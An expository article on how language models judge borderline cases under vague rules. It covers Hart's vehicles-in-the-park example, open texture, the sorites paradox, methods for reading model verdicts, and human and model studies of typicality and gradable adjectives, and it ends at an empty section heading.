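# How language models apply stated rules to borderline cases and novel entities

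## Vague words, borderline cases and how a model's verdict is measured

People write most rules in ordinary words, which rarely have exact limits. A rule therefore settles some cases and leaves others open, and whoever applies it has to decide the open ones. People now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for some of these decisions. A user may ask one whether an expenses policy covers a taxi, or whether a post breaks a forum's ban on advertising. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about open cases, and most of the concepts in the much newer experiments on language models come from that debate.

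The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly forbids a car. A bicycle is a harder case, because it carries a person on wheels, as a car does, but has no engine and weighs little. A waist-high robot that delivers parcels is something the council that passed the rule had never imagined.

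The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, and the car is clearly in the extension of "vehicle". The bicycle is a borderline case because even someone who knows all the facts could not clearly say whether the word applies to it. A vague predicate is a word with no sharp boundary between what it applies to and what it doesn't. "Tall" is vague along a single scale, height. "Vehicle" has no such scale, but vagueness can also lie in which features count and how much each one weighs, according to the entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The same entry cites a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and some contradicted their own earlier answers.

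Ignorance can produce the same hesitation. If a tarpaulin hides whatever is on a trailer, the park attendant cannot tell whether the rule forbids it, but lifting the tarpaulin may settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry calls this a relative borderline case, because the question is open only relative to some way of finding out. A boy may be a borderline case of obesity when judged by eye but a clear one once his mother calculates his body mass index. The doubt comes from the word itself only in an absolute borderline case, which no possible inquiry would settle.

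Ambiguity differs from vagueness. "Vehicle" can also mean the liquid that carries a drug, so a pharmacist could read the park sign in two ways, and the council can remove the doubt by stating which meaning it intended. That wouldn't settle whether a bicycle is a vehicle. The council could add "including bicycles", but that would create a new, more precise rule rather than report what the old word meant. The cognitive science encyclopedia instead treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the rival precise meanings lie very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". An experiment can rely on the practical difference without settling this disagreement, because specifying the intended meaning in a question resolves the pharmacist's ambiguity but not whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle.

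The robot illustrates what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann in 1945 called open texture, the possibility that a word precise enough for all known cases leaves some unforeseen case undecided. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) takes a stricter definition from Waismann, under which a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether it applies. Waismann's deliberately strange examples included a cat that grows to a gigantic size and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The paper also quotes a less exotic example from a dictionary of philosophy, the word "mother", which gave little trouble until technology allowed one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. Waismann held that more exact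 rules can remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can list the gaps in advance, so the council could name many devices in its rule and still encounter one it had not foreseen.

Some philosophers exempt words like "gold" because they think such words pick out a real division in nature, which science will eventually locate. This reason does not apply to words for artefacts, such as "vehicle". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises a different objection, that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. A similar problem arises in tests of language models. A model may hesitate over a new device simply because its training data, which stop at a date called the training cutoff, contain no description of it. Describing the device fully in the question removes most of that ignorance, so any remaining hesitation is better evidence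 about the word's meaning.

Hart brought these ideas into law. In Hart's account, a general word has a core of settled cases, such as the car, and a penumbra of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others. (Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose.) New inventions keep adding to the penumbra, where, Hart wrote, "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart adopted the term "open texture" and gave a reason for it that applies only to rules. A council that bans vehicles has chosen quiet over cars, but it has not weighed quiet against children's pleasure in electric toy cars, which nobody had thought of. The rule's aim is therefore as unfinished as its wording. Hart used the term more loosely than Waismann, applying it to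 the bicycle as well as to the unforeseen toy. Waismann's narrower sense is more useful for sorting experiments, since a model's training data may contain thousands of arguments about bicycles and none about the robot.

### The sorites paradox

Vague words also give rise to a paradox, usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC and named after *soros*, the Greek for "heap". One of the versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry needs only two premises:

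1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. For every number *n*, if *n* grains do not make a heap, then *n* + 1 grains do not make a heap.
3. Therefore, one million grains do not make a heap.

Premise 2 states tolerance, the principle that a tiny difference between two cases cannot change whether a vague word applies. The argument applies this principle along a sorites series, a sequence of barely different cases that runs between a clear yes and a clear no. Enlarging a toy car by a millimetre at a time until it is full-sized produces such a series for the park rule. If no single millimetre turns a toy into a vehicle, the full-sized car is not a vehicle either and may enter the park. Rejecting premise 2 is the obvious way to avoid such conclusions, but in classical logic it implies that there is an exact number of grains that do not make a heap but would with one more.

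The epistemic theory holds that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, and that vagueness is our ignorance of that number. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it is true on every admissible way of making the word precise, so "there is a last non-heap" is true even though no statement naming a particular number as the last non-heap is true. Degree-based theories let truth range from 0 to 1, so the claim that one grain makes no difference is very nearly true at each step, but the small shortfalls add up over a million steps.

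### Testing without an answer key

None of these theories gives an experimenter an answer key. Epistemicists believe that the bicycle question has a right answer that nobody can know, while supervaluationists believe it has none. Degree theorists would object to requiring a yes or no, much as the mathematician Émile Borel did in 1907. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought such questions "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". A court can stipulate that bicycles are vehicles, but testing a model on that question afterwards measures whether it knows the ruling.

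An experimenter can compare the model's verdict with a reference, most obviously human judgment. The useful figure is the human response distribution, the share of people who give each answer to an item. If 60 people in 100 call the bicycle a vehicle, a model that answers "yes" every time agrees with the majority but doesn't reproduce the disagreement. It is less clear whether it should. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, describe borderline cases as leaving room for variation both between speakers and within a single speaker, so a model might reasonably resemble one person or the whole group. The other 40 people have not made a mistake, and neither has a model that sides with them. Low agreement is a problem mainly when it extends to clear cases such as the car.

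A subtler test of agreement checks whether the model ever treats a case as borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar test for language pupils, in which a pupil who sees no borderline cases of "noonish" has not yet mastered the suffix "-ish". But the same entry cites the philosopher Diana Raffman's finding that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that competent speakers need not recognise borderline cases for every vague word.

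Testing a model for consistency requires no human data. The experimenter gives the model the same case again, reworded or in another language, and checks for phrasing sensitivity, which is a change of verdict caused by the wording alone. A model can easily pass this test for bad reasons, since one that rejects everything is perfectly consistent. People also waver over borderline cases, so a model that wavers over a bicycle is behaving rather like a person. A verdict that changes systematically with the wording is more worrying, because the rule and the case are still the same.

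Experimenters can also test whether the verdict responds to the right features by changing the case one feature at a time. Making the robot heavier or faster might properly change the answer, but painting it green should not. Which features are right is partly an open question. For Hart, applying a rule in the penumbra means asking whether the new case resembles the plain case "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects, and relevance depends on the aims one attributes to the rule. Someone who thinks the park rule protects quiet will care about the motor, and someone who thinks it protects toddlers will care about speed. Changing an irrelevant feature such as the paint is a cleaner test, because it is hard to think of an aim that would make the paint matter.

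### Reading the verdict

Studying how a model applies a rule requires identifying the model's verdict, which is harder than it sounds. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and may well continue a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer requests. Post-training is all training after the initial stage of text prediction, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs over others.

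A setting called temperature governs how the program picks a token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the program chooses that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the program draws from the model's own probabilities. At lower temperatures it picks the most likely token more often, and at zero (greedy decoding) it always picks that token. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at $T = 1$. With the same model scores, "yes" comes up 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 55% of the time at 2, and always at zero.

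Researchers measure a model's verdict in three main ways. The first uses token probability, which is the probability that the model gives to a particular next token. The experimenter asks "Is a bicycle a vehicle? Answer yes or no" and computes $P(\text{yes})/(P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no}))$ before the model has written anything. The second is repeated sampling, in which the experimenter asks the question many times at a temperature above zero and counts the answers. With one-word answers at $T = 1$, the proportion of each answer approaches its token probability. If the true probability is 0.6, the proportion in a hundred samples will typically be off by about five percentage points. The third is a numerical rating, in which the experimenter asks, for example, how far a bicycle counts as a vehicle from 0 to 100. The experimenter then uses either the number the model writes or the expected rating,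 which is the average of all possible answers weighted by their probabilities.

These readings can disagree without any error, because a forced choice and a rating are different questions. A model that places the bicycle exactly in the middle might write "50" every time we ask for a rating and "no" every time we force a choice. Its token probability for "yes" would then be close to zero, as it would be for a park bench.

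Other disagreements come from how the verdict is measured. The model may put much of its probability on words that the experimenter does not count, such as "It" or "That". *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models generally put more probability on the relevant answer words than their base versions did, so a base model's ratio of "yes" to "no" may be based on a small share of its total probability. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared token probabilities with repeated sampling to measure whether models treat various entities, some of them fictional, as real. The two methods correlated at 0.974, but token probabilities overstated how strongly the models believed the fictional entities were real. Either method would therefore probably work for ranking cases from clear to doubtful, but a claim that a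 model's 60% matches the public's 60% needs more care.

The first word of a reply may also fail to match the rest. In early work on multiple-choice questions, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested newer models and found the mismatch more common after negative questions. Eight models read short moral stories in six languages and had to begin each reply with yes or no. Each reply was scored once by its opening word and once by what the whole sentence asserted, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5, one of the eight models. After plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), the two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies, and the two sets of story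 scores had a median correlation of 0.99. After negative questions ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), the readings conflicted in 31.3% of replies, and the median correlation fell to 0.67. The study used the opening word each model wrote, not its probability, but the probability of "yes" is just as hard to interpret when the meaning of "yes" is unclear.

Plain questions caused a smaller problem, a bias towards answering "no". By Huang and colleagues' measure, models were on average 22 percentage points less likely to endorse an evaluation such as "wrong" when the question named it than when the question named its opposite. In the park example, an experimenter can largely cancel this bias by asking both "Is it forbidden?" and "Is it allowed?" and averaging the results.

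Post-training makes verdict probabilities harder to interpret, because a probability near 1 can reflect a habit of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on a set of school mathematics problems, while the base version spread its probability more widely. Forcing the tuned model to start with a different token hardly changed how often it solved the problem. The first token of a solution is not a verdict, so this result does not show that tuned models are overconfident about borderline cases such as bicycles.

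Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probability of a final "yes" then depends on that reasoning. If $r$ is one passage of reasoning, the overall probability of "yes" is $\sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{yes}\mid r)$. Reading the final token's probability after a single passage gives only $P(\text{yes}\mid r)$ for that passage, which may be near 0 or 1 even if other passages would lead to the opposite answer. Sampling whole replies estimates the overall probability.

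The ratings that models write tend to bunch on a few numbers. *Don't Ask* (2026) collected 32,000 self-ratings from eight models on a scale from 0 to 9. Under greedy decoding, the digits had an entropy, a measure of spread, of between 0.53 and 1.06 bits, where 0 means the same digit every time and 3.32 means an even spread over all ten. The expected ratings, which are averages of the digits weighted by their probabilities, were about as spread out as digits sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Two borderline cases can therefore receive the same written number even though the underlying probabilities differ. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), a study of generalisations such as "ravens are black", written and expected ratings correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99, depending on the model and the question. Part of the difference between written and expected ratings arises because a model may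 write a number in pieces. For example, if "50" has a probability of 0.3 and 71, 72, 75 and 78 have 0.15 each, "50" is the most probable number, but a model that picks the most probable digit at each step will start with 7, because the numbers starting with 7 have a total probability of 0.6.

How much to trust a single stated number seems to depend on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs about events from many different responses, and found that in the best models one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief. In weak models it recovered much less. Earlier research summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. But these results concern uncertainty about facts, such as a 70% chance of rain, which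 a forecaster can compare with the weather. No later event can show whether 70 out of 100 is the right rating for a bicycle as a vehicle, so even the good results only weakly support ratings of borderline cases.

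## Gradual series and fuzzy categories

A sorites test measures a model's verdicts along a whole sorites series. The experimenter asks whether one grain of sand makes a heap, then ten grains, then a hundred, and records the model's probability of answering "yes" each time. The location of the flip is the number of grains at which the more likely answer changes from "no" to "yes", and its steepness is how fast the probability rises around that number. A test can also check for an order effect, where the flip occurs at a different number when the piles grow from one question to the next than when they shrink.

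An S-shaped logistic curve describes location and steepness conveniently. Suppose that for $n$ grains a model gives

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4(\log_{10} n - 3)}}.$$

The 3 sets the midpoint, where the probability is 0.5, at $10^3$, or 1,000 grains, and the 4 sets the steepness. The probability is about 0.02 at 100 grains and 0.98 at 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 grains raises it by about 0.0004, and the largest increase from a single grain, near 470 grains, is about 0.0006.

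Whether this model respects tolerance depends on what we count as its verdict. Under greedy decoding, the verdict is the most likely answer, which is "no" at 999 grains and "yes" at 1,001, so the model violates tolerance. If the verdict is the probability of "yes", no grain makes a noticeable difference, and the tiny increases add up much as degree theorists describe. If we sample at a temperature of 1, the answers for 1,000 and 1,001 grains differ about half the time. Two answers for the same 1,000 grains differ just as often, so the extra grain explains almost none of the disagreement.

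Anyone who must say yes or no, rejects one grain, accepts a million and always answers the same way about the same pile has to switch somewhere. The flip under greedy decoding is therefore neither a defect nor evidence that the model treats "heap" as a word with a sharp boundary. Steepness is more informative, but it depends on the temperature. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a temperature of $T$ turns the 4 in the formula into $4/T$. The probability climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 between roughly 280 and 3,500 grains at a temperature of 1, and between about 530 and 1,900 at 0.5. The location stays at 1,000 grains whatever the temperature.

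A sorites test can also reveal a clear mistake without an answer key. If a model calls 500 grains a heap but denies that 600 grains piled the same way are a heap, it is wrong on every theory of vagueness.

### How people divide a gradual series

*Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use* (Huang 2012) tested whether people follow tolerance when they sort things. Forty native English speakers at Cambridge looked at sets of seven pictures and ticked the ones that fitted a description, such as the leaves that were withered. Naming the kind of object fixed the comparison class. In each set, three pictures clearly fitted the description, three clearly did not, and one was borderline. Adjacent pictures differed by ten units of hue or shape for half the participants and by five for the other half. If people followed tolerance, those who saw the smaller steps should have applied the word further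 along the series.

With the larger steps, the average share of people who ticked a picture fell from 93% for the clearest case to 91%, then 76%, then 29% for the borderline picture. With the smaller steps, it fell from 95% to 88%, then 61%, then 37.5%. Every clear non-case stayed below 7% in both versions. Huang concluded that the sorites paradox may be a "pseudo-problem" for the everyday use of vague words.

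That seems too strong, because seven pictures make a very short sorites series, and showing them all at once invites people to split them into two groups. Huang considered showing them one at a time, which might have made tolerance last longer, but expected that people would tire of remembering earlier pictures and start judging each one alone. The experiment does show that people can stop applying a word partway along a series even when the steps are small. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's observation that we use vague words successfully all the time without reaching absurd conclusions.

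The gradual decline in these averages, from 93% to 29%, could come entirely from people who each draw a sharp line, but in different places. A model whose probability of "yes" follows the group's curve may therefore not match any individual in the group.

The neighbouring pictures also mattered. A picture ten units on the positive side of the borderline one got ticks from 76% of people when it was the third-clearest case in its set, and from 88% when it was the second-clearest. In a second experiment with 60 students, Huang kept the borderline picture fixed and changed the pictures around it. Between about 32% and 47% of people ticked the borderline picture, and the share was highest when the picture lay closer to the clear cases than to the clear non-cases. The difference was statistically significant overall (p = 0.037) but did not appear for ripe tomatoes and long candles. With only 20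 people per version, these results are rough. Still, researchers who show a model one picture at a time and compare its answers with those of people who saw the whole set are comparing results from two different tests.

There is less evidence on how the order of cases affects judgments. *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, by Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, mentions an unpublished experiment in which the philosopher Hans Kamp used colour patches to look for hysteresis, a dependence of present judgments on earlier ones. It also mentions later data from Diana Raffman that do show the effect in colour judgments. Huang's experiments cannot test for hysteresis because the pictures appeared together in random order.

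Ticking a box or leaving it blank also forces a choice between two answers, whereas Serchuk and colleagues offered six. They asked 350 Canadian undergraduates to imagine a woman, Susan, who is somewhere between the clearly rich and the clearly non-rich, or between the clearly heavy and the clearly non-heavy. The students then chose an answer to describe the status of sentences such as "Susan is rich". The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

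| Answer | "Susan is heavy" | "Susan is rich" |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 6 |
| Not true, but also not false | 31 | 29 |
| Partially true and partially false | 26 | 18 |
| False | 13 | 27 |
| Both true and false | 9 | 9 |
| True or false, but I don't know which | 12 | 12 |

No answer won a majority for either word. Only about one student in eight chose the last answer, which is closest to the epistemic theory. This doesn't refute the theory, since people can be wrong about their own language, but it does show how much information a yes-or-no question loses. Most of these students would have had to choose between two replies they had just declined to give. Sentences with "definitely", such as "Susan is definitely rich", were much easier to judge, and for each word 73% called the sentence false. Adding "definitely" to a question for a model therefore changes the question.

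Asking people directly where the boundary lies works badly. In another of the experiments, some students completed a sentence saying that it is true to call a man old if his age is at least a certain number, and their average answer was 59. Others gave the smallest age at which a man is still old enough to count as "old", and their average was 39. The first wording allows a safe answer, since a man of 70 or more is old even if "old" starts earlier, while the second requires the boundary itself. Some students left the question blank or wrote that it was absurd. Researchers can avoid this problem with a sorites test, which lets them infer the boundary from many separate verdicts.

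Responses to the tolerance principle also depend on how it is worded. Serchuk and colleagues gave 243 students several statements and asked which best expressed the vagueness of "heap" or "rich". One was the conditional that if a given pile is a heap, it remains one after losing a grain. Of the students, 63% ranked it above the denial that the pile is a heap before the loss but not after it, and 77% ranked it above the statement that either the pile is not a heap to begin with or it is one after the loss. The three are equivalent in classical logic. The students were ranking how well each statement expressed vagueness, not saying whether they believed it, so this is weak evidence about what people accept. But it is a good reason not to test a model's tolerance by asking whether it agrees with just one version of the premise.

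### Sorites tests of models

The most careful test of a model on this question is now dated. In *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021) studied LXMERT, a small model that answers questions about images. They collected yes-or-no questions containing "sunny", "cloudy", "young", "adult", "new" or "old" from two standard datasets of questions about photographs. People answered on a slider from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes").

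When the researchers arranged the photographs by average human rating, the ratings formed an S-shaped curve with many values in the middle. LXMERT's outputs for the same photographs were almost all 0 or 1. The model could also have answered "partly cloudy" or "overcast", but it gave more than 98% of its probability to "yes" and "no".

The slider in Huang's data helps show whether a middling average reflects middling answers or disagreement. People's ratings of the borderline photographs were fairly close together, so the middle of the curve came from individuals who gave middling answers as well as from disagreement. However, the researchers had first removed raters whose answers fell on the majority's side of the scale less than 75% of the time, which would have made the remaining ratings look more alike.

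LXMERT also made more mistakes on borderline photographs. On one set of questions about "sunny", it gave the accepted answer 99.7% of the time when all ten people agreed and 69.8% when at least one dissented. Some of that drop is expected, because agreement with a majority has to fall where people disagree among themselves. The human curve was also smooth partly because the human ratings determined the order of the photographs.

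Neither point explains why the model's outputs bunched at the extremes. A likelier cause is the training data, in which each photograph was labelled with a single answer. A model could in principle still learn intermediate probabilities from such data, because similar skies will sometimes have different labels, but LXMERT evidently did not.

Few researchers have tested recent language models on gradual series. The closest match to the textbook sorites paradox is an informal measurement posted online in November 2025, which used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" for piles of 1 to 100 million grains. Asking directly whether a pile was a heap did not work, because the model agreed with the question's framing. When the prompt included a few worked examples, most models, including those from Mistral and DeepSeek, produced an S-shaped curve. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, stayed between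 about 0.35 and 0.55 over almost the whole range.

Llama was about as unsure of one grain as of 100 million, so it missed even the clear cases. People hesitate over a middling pile, but not over a single grain. This makes it hard to accept the suggestion, from the person who ran the test, that Llama's flat line was the most honest reflection of how people use the word "heap". The S-shaped curves are also difficult to interpret, since the worked examples may have indicated roughly where a heap begins. Repeating the test with different examples would show whether the point where the models change their answer moves with them.

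Asking a model about the boundary in general can't replace asking it about each case in the series. The AI company Opper asked 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, about sand on a table, and all 13 denied that there is a precise point at which the sand becomes a pile. Any of them could still switch from "no" to "yes" at one particular grain if asked about each amount of sand in turn.

The order effect in language models remains essentially unmeasured. To test for it, an experimenter would have to keep the previous questions and answers in the prompt, because a model that gets each pile in a fresh conversation has no earlier answers to influence it. The experimenter could then present the piles from smallest to largest in one conversation and from largest to smallest in another, to see whether an early "no" makes later ones more likely.

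### Typicality and membership

Most rules depend on nouns such as "vehicle", and few nouns have a single scale like the number of grains. Research on nouns distinguishes membership, which is whether something belongs to a category, from typicality, which is how good an example of the category it is. A penguin is an atypical bird but clearly a bird, so a ban on feeding birds applies to penguins as fully as to robins. By contrast, it is unclear whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

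A low typicality score can mean that something is an atypical member of a category or that it isn't a member at all. For example, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's 1973 ratings include the bat as an atypical bird, though a bat isn't a bird. McCloskey and Glucksberg dealt with this by collecting two kinds of rating for 449 items in 18 categories, one for how typical each item was and another for how certain people were that it belonged.

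*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with these norms and two sets of Rosch's, 1,049 items in all. The researchers used a program to group the items by how close their embeddings were, without asking the models any questions. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The researchers scored the match between these groups and the human categories by adjusted mutual information, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger.

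Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with the human ratings of typicality. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models built to generate text, as chatbots are.

The paper describes this as success with category boundaries and failure with fine distinctions inside them. But grouping shows only that a model's embeddings separate furniture from birds. It doesn't test the boundary between furniture and things that are barely furniture, which is the one that matters for a rule. The poor typicality result is also about embeddings, and a model with unhelpful embeddings for "robin" and "bird" might still answer questions about them well.

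Other methods give higher figures. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) review earlier work in which ChatGPT's written typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. They also cite a 2021 study by Misra and colleagues, which tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with human typicality ratings. The models and items differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the measurement method probably accounts for part of the gap.

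The 2021 result showed that the models' responses to statements about membership, such as "Football is a sport", partly tracked typicality. This makes token probabilities easy to misread. If a model gives "a penguin is a bird" a lower probability than "a robin is a bird", robins may simply be called birds more often in its training data, so the difference does not show that the model is uncertain whether penguins are birds.

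Pedrotti and colleagues' own experiment used narrower categories, such as kinds of dog rather than kinds of animal. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things and gave eight models the same task. They then ranked the answers for each category by availability, roughly how readily an answer comes to mind. The five most available human answers for "dog" were labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The best-matching model, Nemo-12B, shared three of those but had beagle and Siberian husky instead of the other two. Across all categories, Nemo-12B's top five overlapped with the human top five by only 24%.

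We can't easily judge how bad that is without knowing how closely a second group of Italians would match the first. Also, a beagle is fully a dog even though it comes to mind later. Some of the models' answers were plainly wrong, though. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest share of expressions found in a large collection of Italian text (82%), but it still extended the phrase for a five-armed candelabrum to one with 13 arms and invented a geranium with rosemary leaves.

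The models did much better when they had to recognise a category. Given up to ten of the human answers, they picked the right category out of 187 everyday ones 84% to 98% of the time. They did worse when choosing from only 12 broad categories, such as "plant" or "vehicle", scoring 38% to 64%. One reason may be that the answers often contain the everyday word. The Italian for "Christmas fir", for example, contains the word for "fir" but not the word for "plant". The low scores are a poor sign for applying rules, which tend to use broad words. The researchers compared the probabilities of complete sentences, one for each category, and counted the most probable as the model's choice, so here too the models did not answer a question.

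In another task, the models again compared sentences, this time to tell the most available human answer from the least available. Llama-3.1-70B was right about 59% of the time when the two answers were close in availability and 70% when they were far apart, compared with 50% for guessing. People's rankings are presumably also less reliable for the close pairs.

Typicality also applies to events. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, asked people and models how likely one event was to accompany another. If someone thanks their boss, for instance, how likely is it that they mean it, or that they are in tears? The test contained 2,354 situations, each with one follow-up meant to be typical and one meant to be atypical. The researchers compared each model's answers, reduced to "likely" or "unlikely", with the majority of three people. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for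 agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Of 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on scored above 0.4 on both typical follow-ups (0.43) and atypical ones (0.51). Chi and colleagues conclude that models mostly do not share people's sense of which events are typical.

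Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is when one answer dominates. If a person and a model each call 90% of the typical follow-ups likely, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44. The human majority was also a weak standard. GPT-4o, an earlier model, wrote the new follow-ups, and people partly checked and corrected them. At least two of the three raters called the typical follow-up likely and the atypical one unlikely in only 36% of these new situations.

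A model could show a large gap in event typicality and still judge membership correctly. Thanking a boss in tears is unusual, but it is still thanking. Similarly, a company rule that staff must report every gift from a client covers a live goat as well as a box of chocolates. A model could correctly rate the goat as a very unlikely gift and still apply the rule, or it could wrongly treat the goat's oddity as a reason to doubt that it is a gift. Testing for that error requires asking about both typicality and membership for the same items, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did with people.

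### Contradictions among category judgments

A model's category judgments can also contradict one another. In *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) took a small hierarchy of medical specialists from the public database Wikidata and generated clusters of questions whose answers must be consistent. A model that answers that every surgeon is a medical specialist must also answer that a surgeon is a type of medical specialist. Other clusters follow a chain. If an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a pediatric surgeon and a pediatric surgeon is a surgeon, then an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a surgeon.

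The part of the study closest to rule-following used ten invented policies, such as "Only surgeons are required to work no more than four days per week". Nine models answered 14 questions about how each policy applied to particular specialists. Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B each got 19 of the 140 answers wrong (13.6%), but Mixtral's errors fell within four policies and Mistral-7B's within six. If the errors had been randomly distributed, about 87% of the policies would have contained at least one, since $1 - (1 - 0.136)^{14} \approx 0.87$. Both models therefore got some policies entirely right and made repeated errors on others, a pattern the overall error rate does not show.

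Some of the errors may be due to ambiguous questions. One policy allows only pediatric surgeons to perform surgery on patients under 18, and the matching question asks whether every specialist of a given kind may "treat or operate on" such patients. A pediatrician may presumably treat them, so "yes" is defensible even though the policy doesn't allow a pediatrician to operate. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

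None of these categories is vague in the relevant way. A pediatric surgeon, for example, is a surgeon by definition, so a contradiction here is an error. Contradictions about borderline cases are harder to judge, because people contradict classical logic there too. More than half of the students in Serchuk and colleagues' study gave different answers to "Susan is not rich" and "It is not the case that Susan is rich", or to the matching sentences about "heavy". Across the two words, 39% said it was false that Susan either is or is not rich (or heavy), and 19% said it was true that she both is and is not. A model that contradicts itself in the same way about a bicycle may be reproducing ordinary usage.

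## Words such as "tall" and "slightly" that depend on context

Whether someone counts as tall depends on whom we compare them with. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of Malik, a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall. When his babysitter calls him "quite tall", she is comparing him with other boys his age, since he is short for a human being. The group used for the comparison is called the comparison class, and rules often leave it out. A sign that bars tall vans from a car park could mean vans that are tall for a van or tall for a vehicle.

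The paper argues that the speaker's intention generally settles the comparison class. It also holds that language models have no such intentions, so when a model calls something tall, the sentence's meaning is indeterminate unless the model is relying on a user's prompt. That exception covers most cases in which a model applies a rule, because a person chose the rule's words. The model then has to work out which class that person meant, and experiments can test how well it does.

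### Thresholds and comparison classes

"Tall" is a gradable adjective, which means that things can have the property to different degrees. In threshold semantics, a common account of these words, a person $x$ is tall relative to a comparison class $C$ if

$$\text{height}(x) > \theta_C,$$

where $\theta_C$ is the threshold for that class. Suppose the threshold lies one standard deviation, a measure of spread, above the average. If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the threshold for men is 182 cm. If basketball players average 200 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm, theirs is 208 cm. A man of 190 cm is therefore tall for a man but not for a basketball player.

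This formula is too exact to be the whole meaning of "tall". Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, points out that people find it hard to deny that someone a tiny bit shorter than a tall person is also tall, but would readily deny that someone a tiny bit shorter than a person of average height must also be of at least average height. A threshold at exactly 182 cm has the same problem. Some linguists therefore require a tall person's height to "stand out" from the class, which leaves the threshold vague.

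"Taller" needs no threshold, so it isn't vague. If Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm, Kim is taller than Lee, although it would be odd to call Kim tall compared to Lee. A model could therefore rank any group of people by height without being able to identify where "tall" begins.

Some gradable adjectives have a fixed threshold. Strictly speaking, a line is straight only if it has no bend, and it is bent if it has any. Kennedy uses "slightly" to distinguish these adjectives from ones like "long", whose threshold depends on context. "Slightly bent" sounds natural because "bent" starts at a definite minimum. "Slightly long" has to mean "slightly too long", because no minimum length counts as long. A rule that excuses being "slightly late" has a clear lower limit, the deadline, but it still needs an upper one.

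The meaning of "recently" depends on the event, much as the meaning of "tall" depends on the comparison class. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) fits a mathematical model to ratings from 600 native English speakers, 100 for each of six events. The fitted values imply that the rating for "recently" falls to the middle of the scale about two hours after someone brushes their teeth, a month after a birthday and seven and a half months after a wedding. The study did not test language models, but its ratings would make a good human baseline for a rule about what someone has "recently" done.

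### How a listener can infer the threshold

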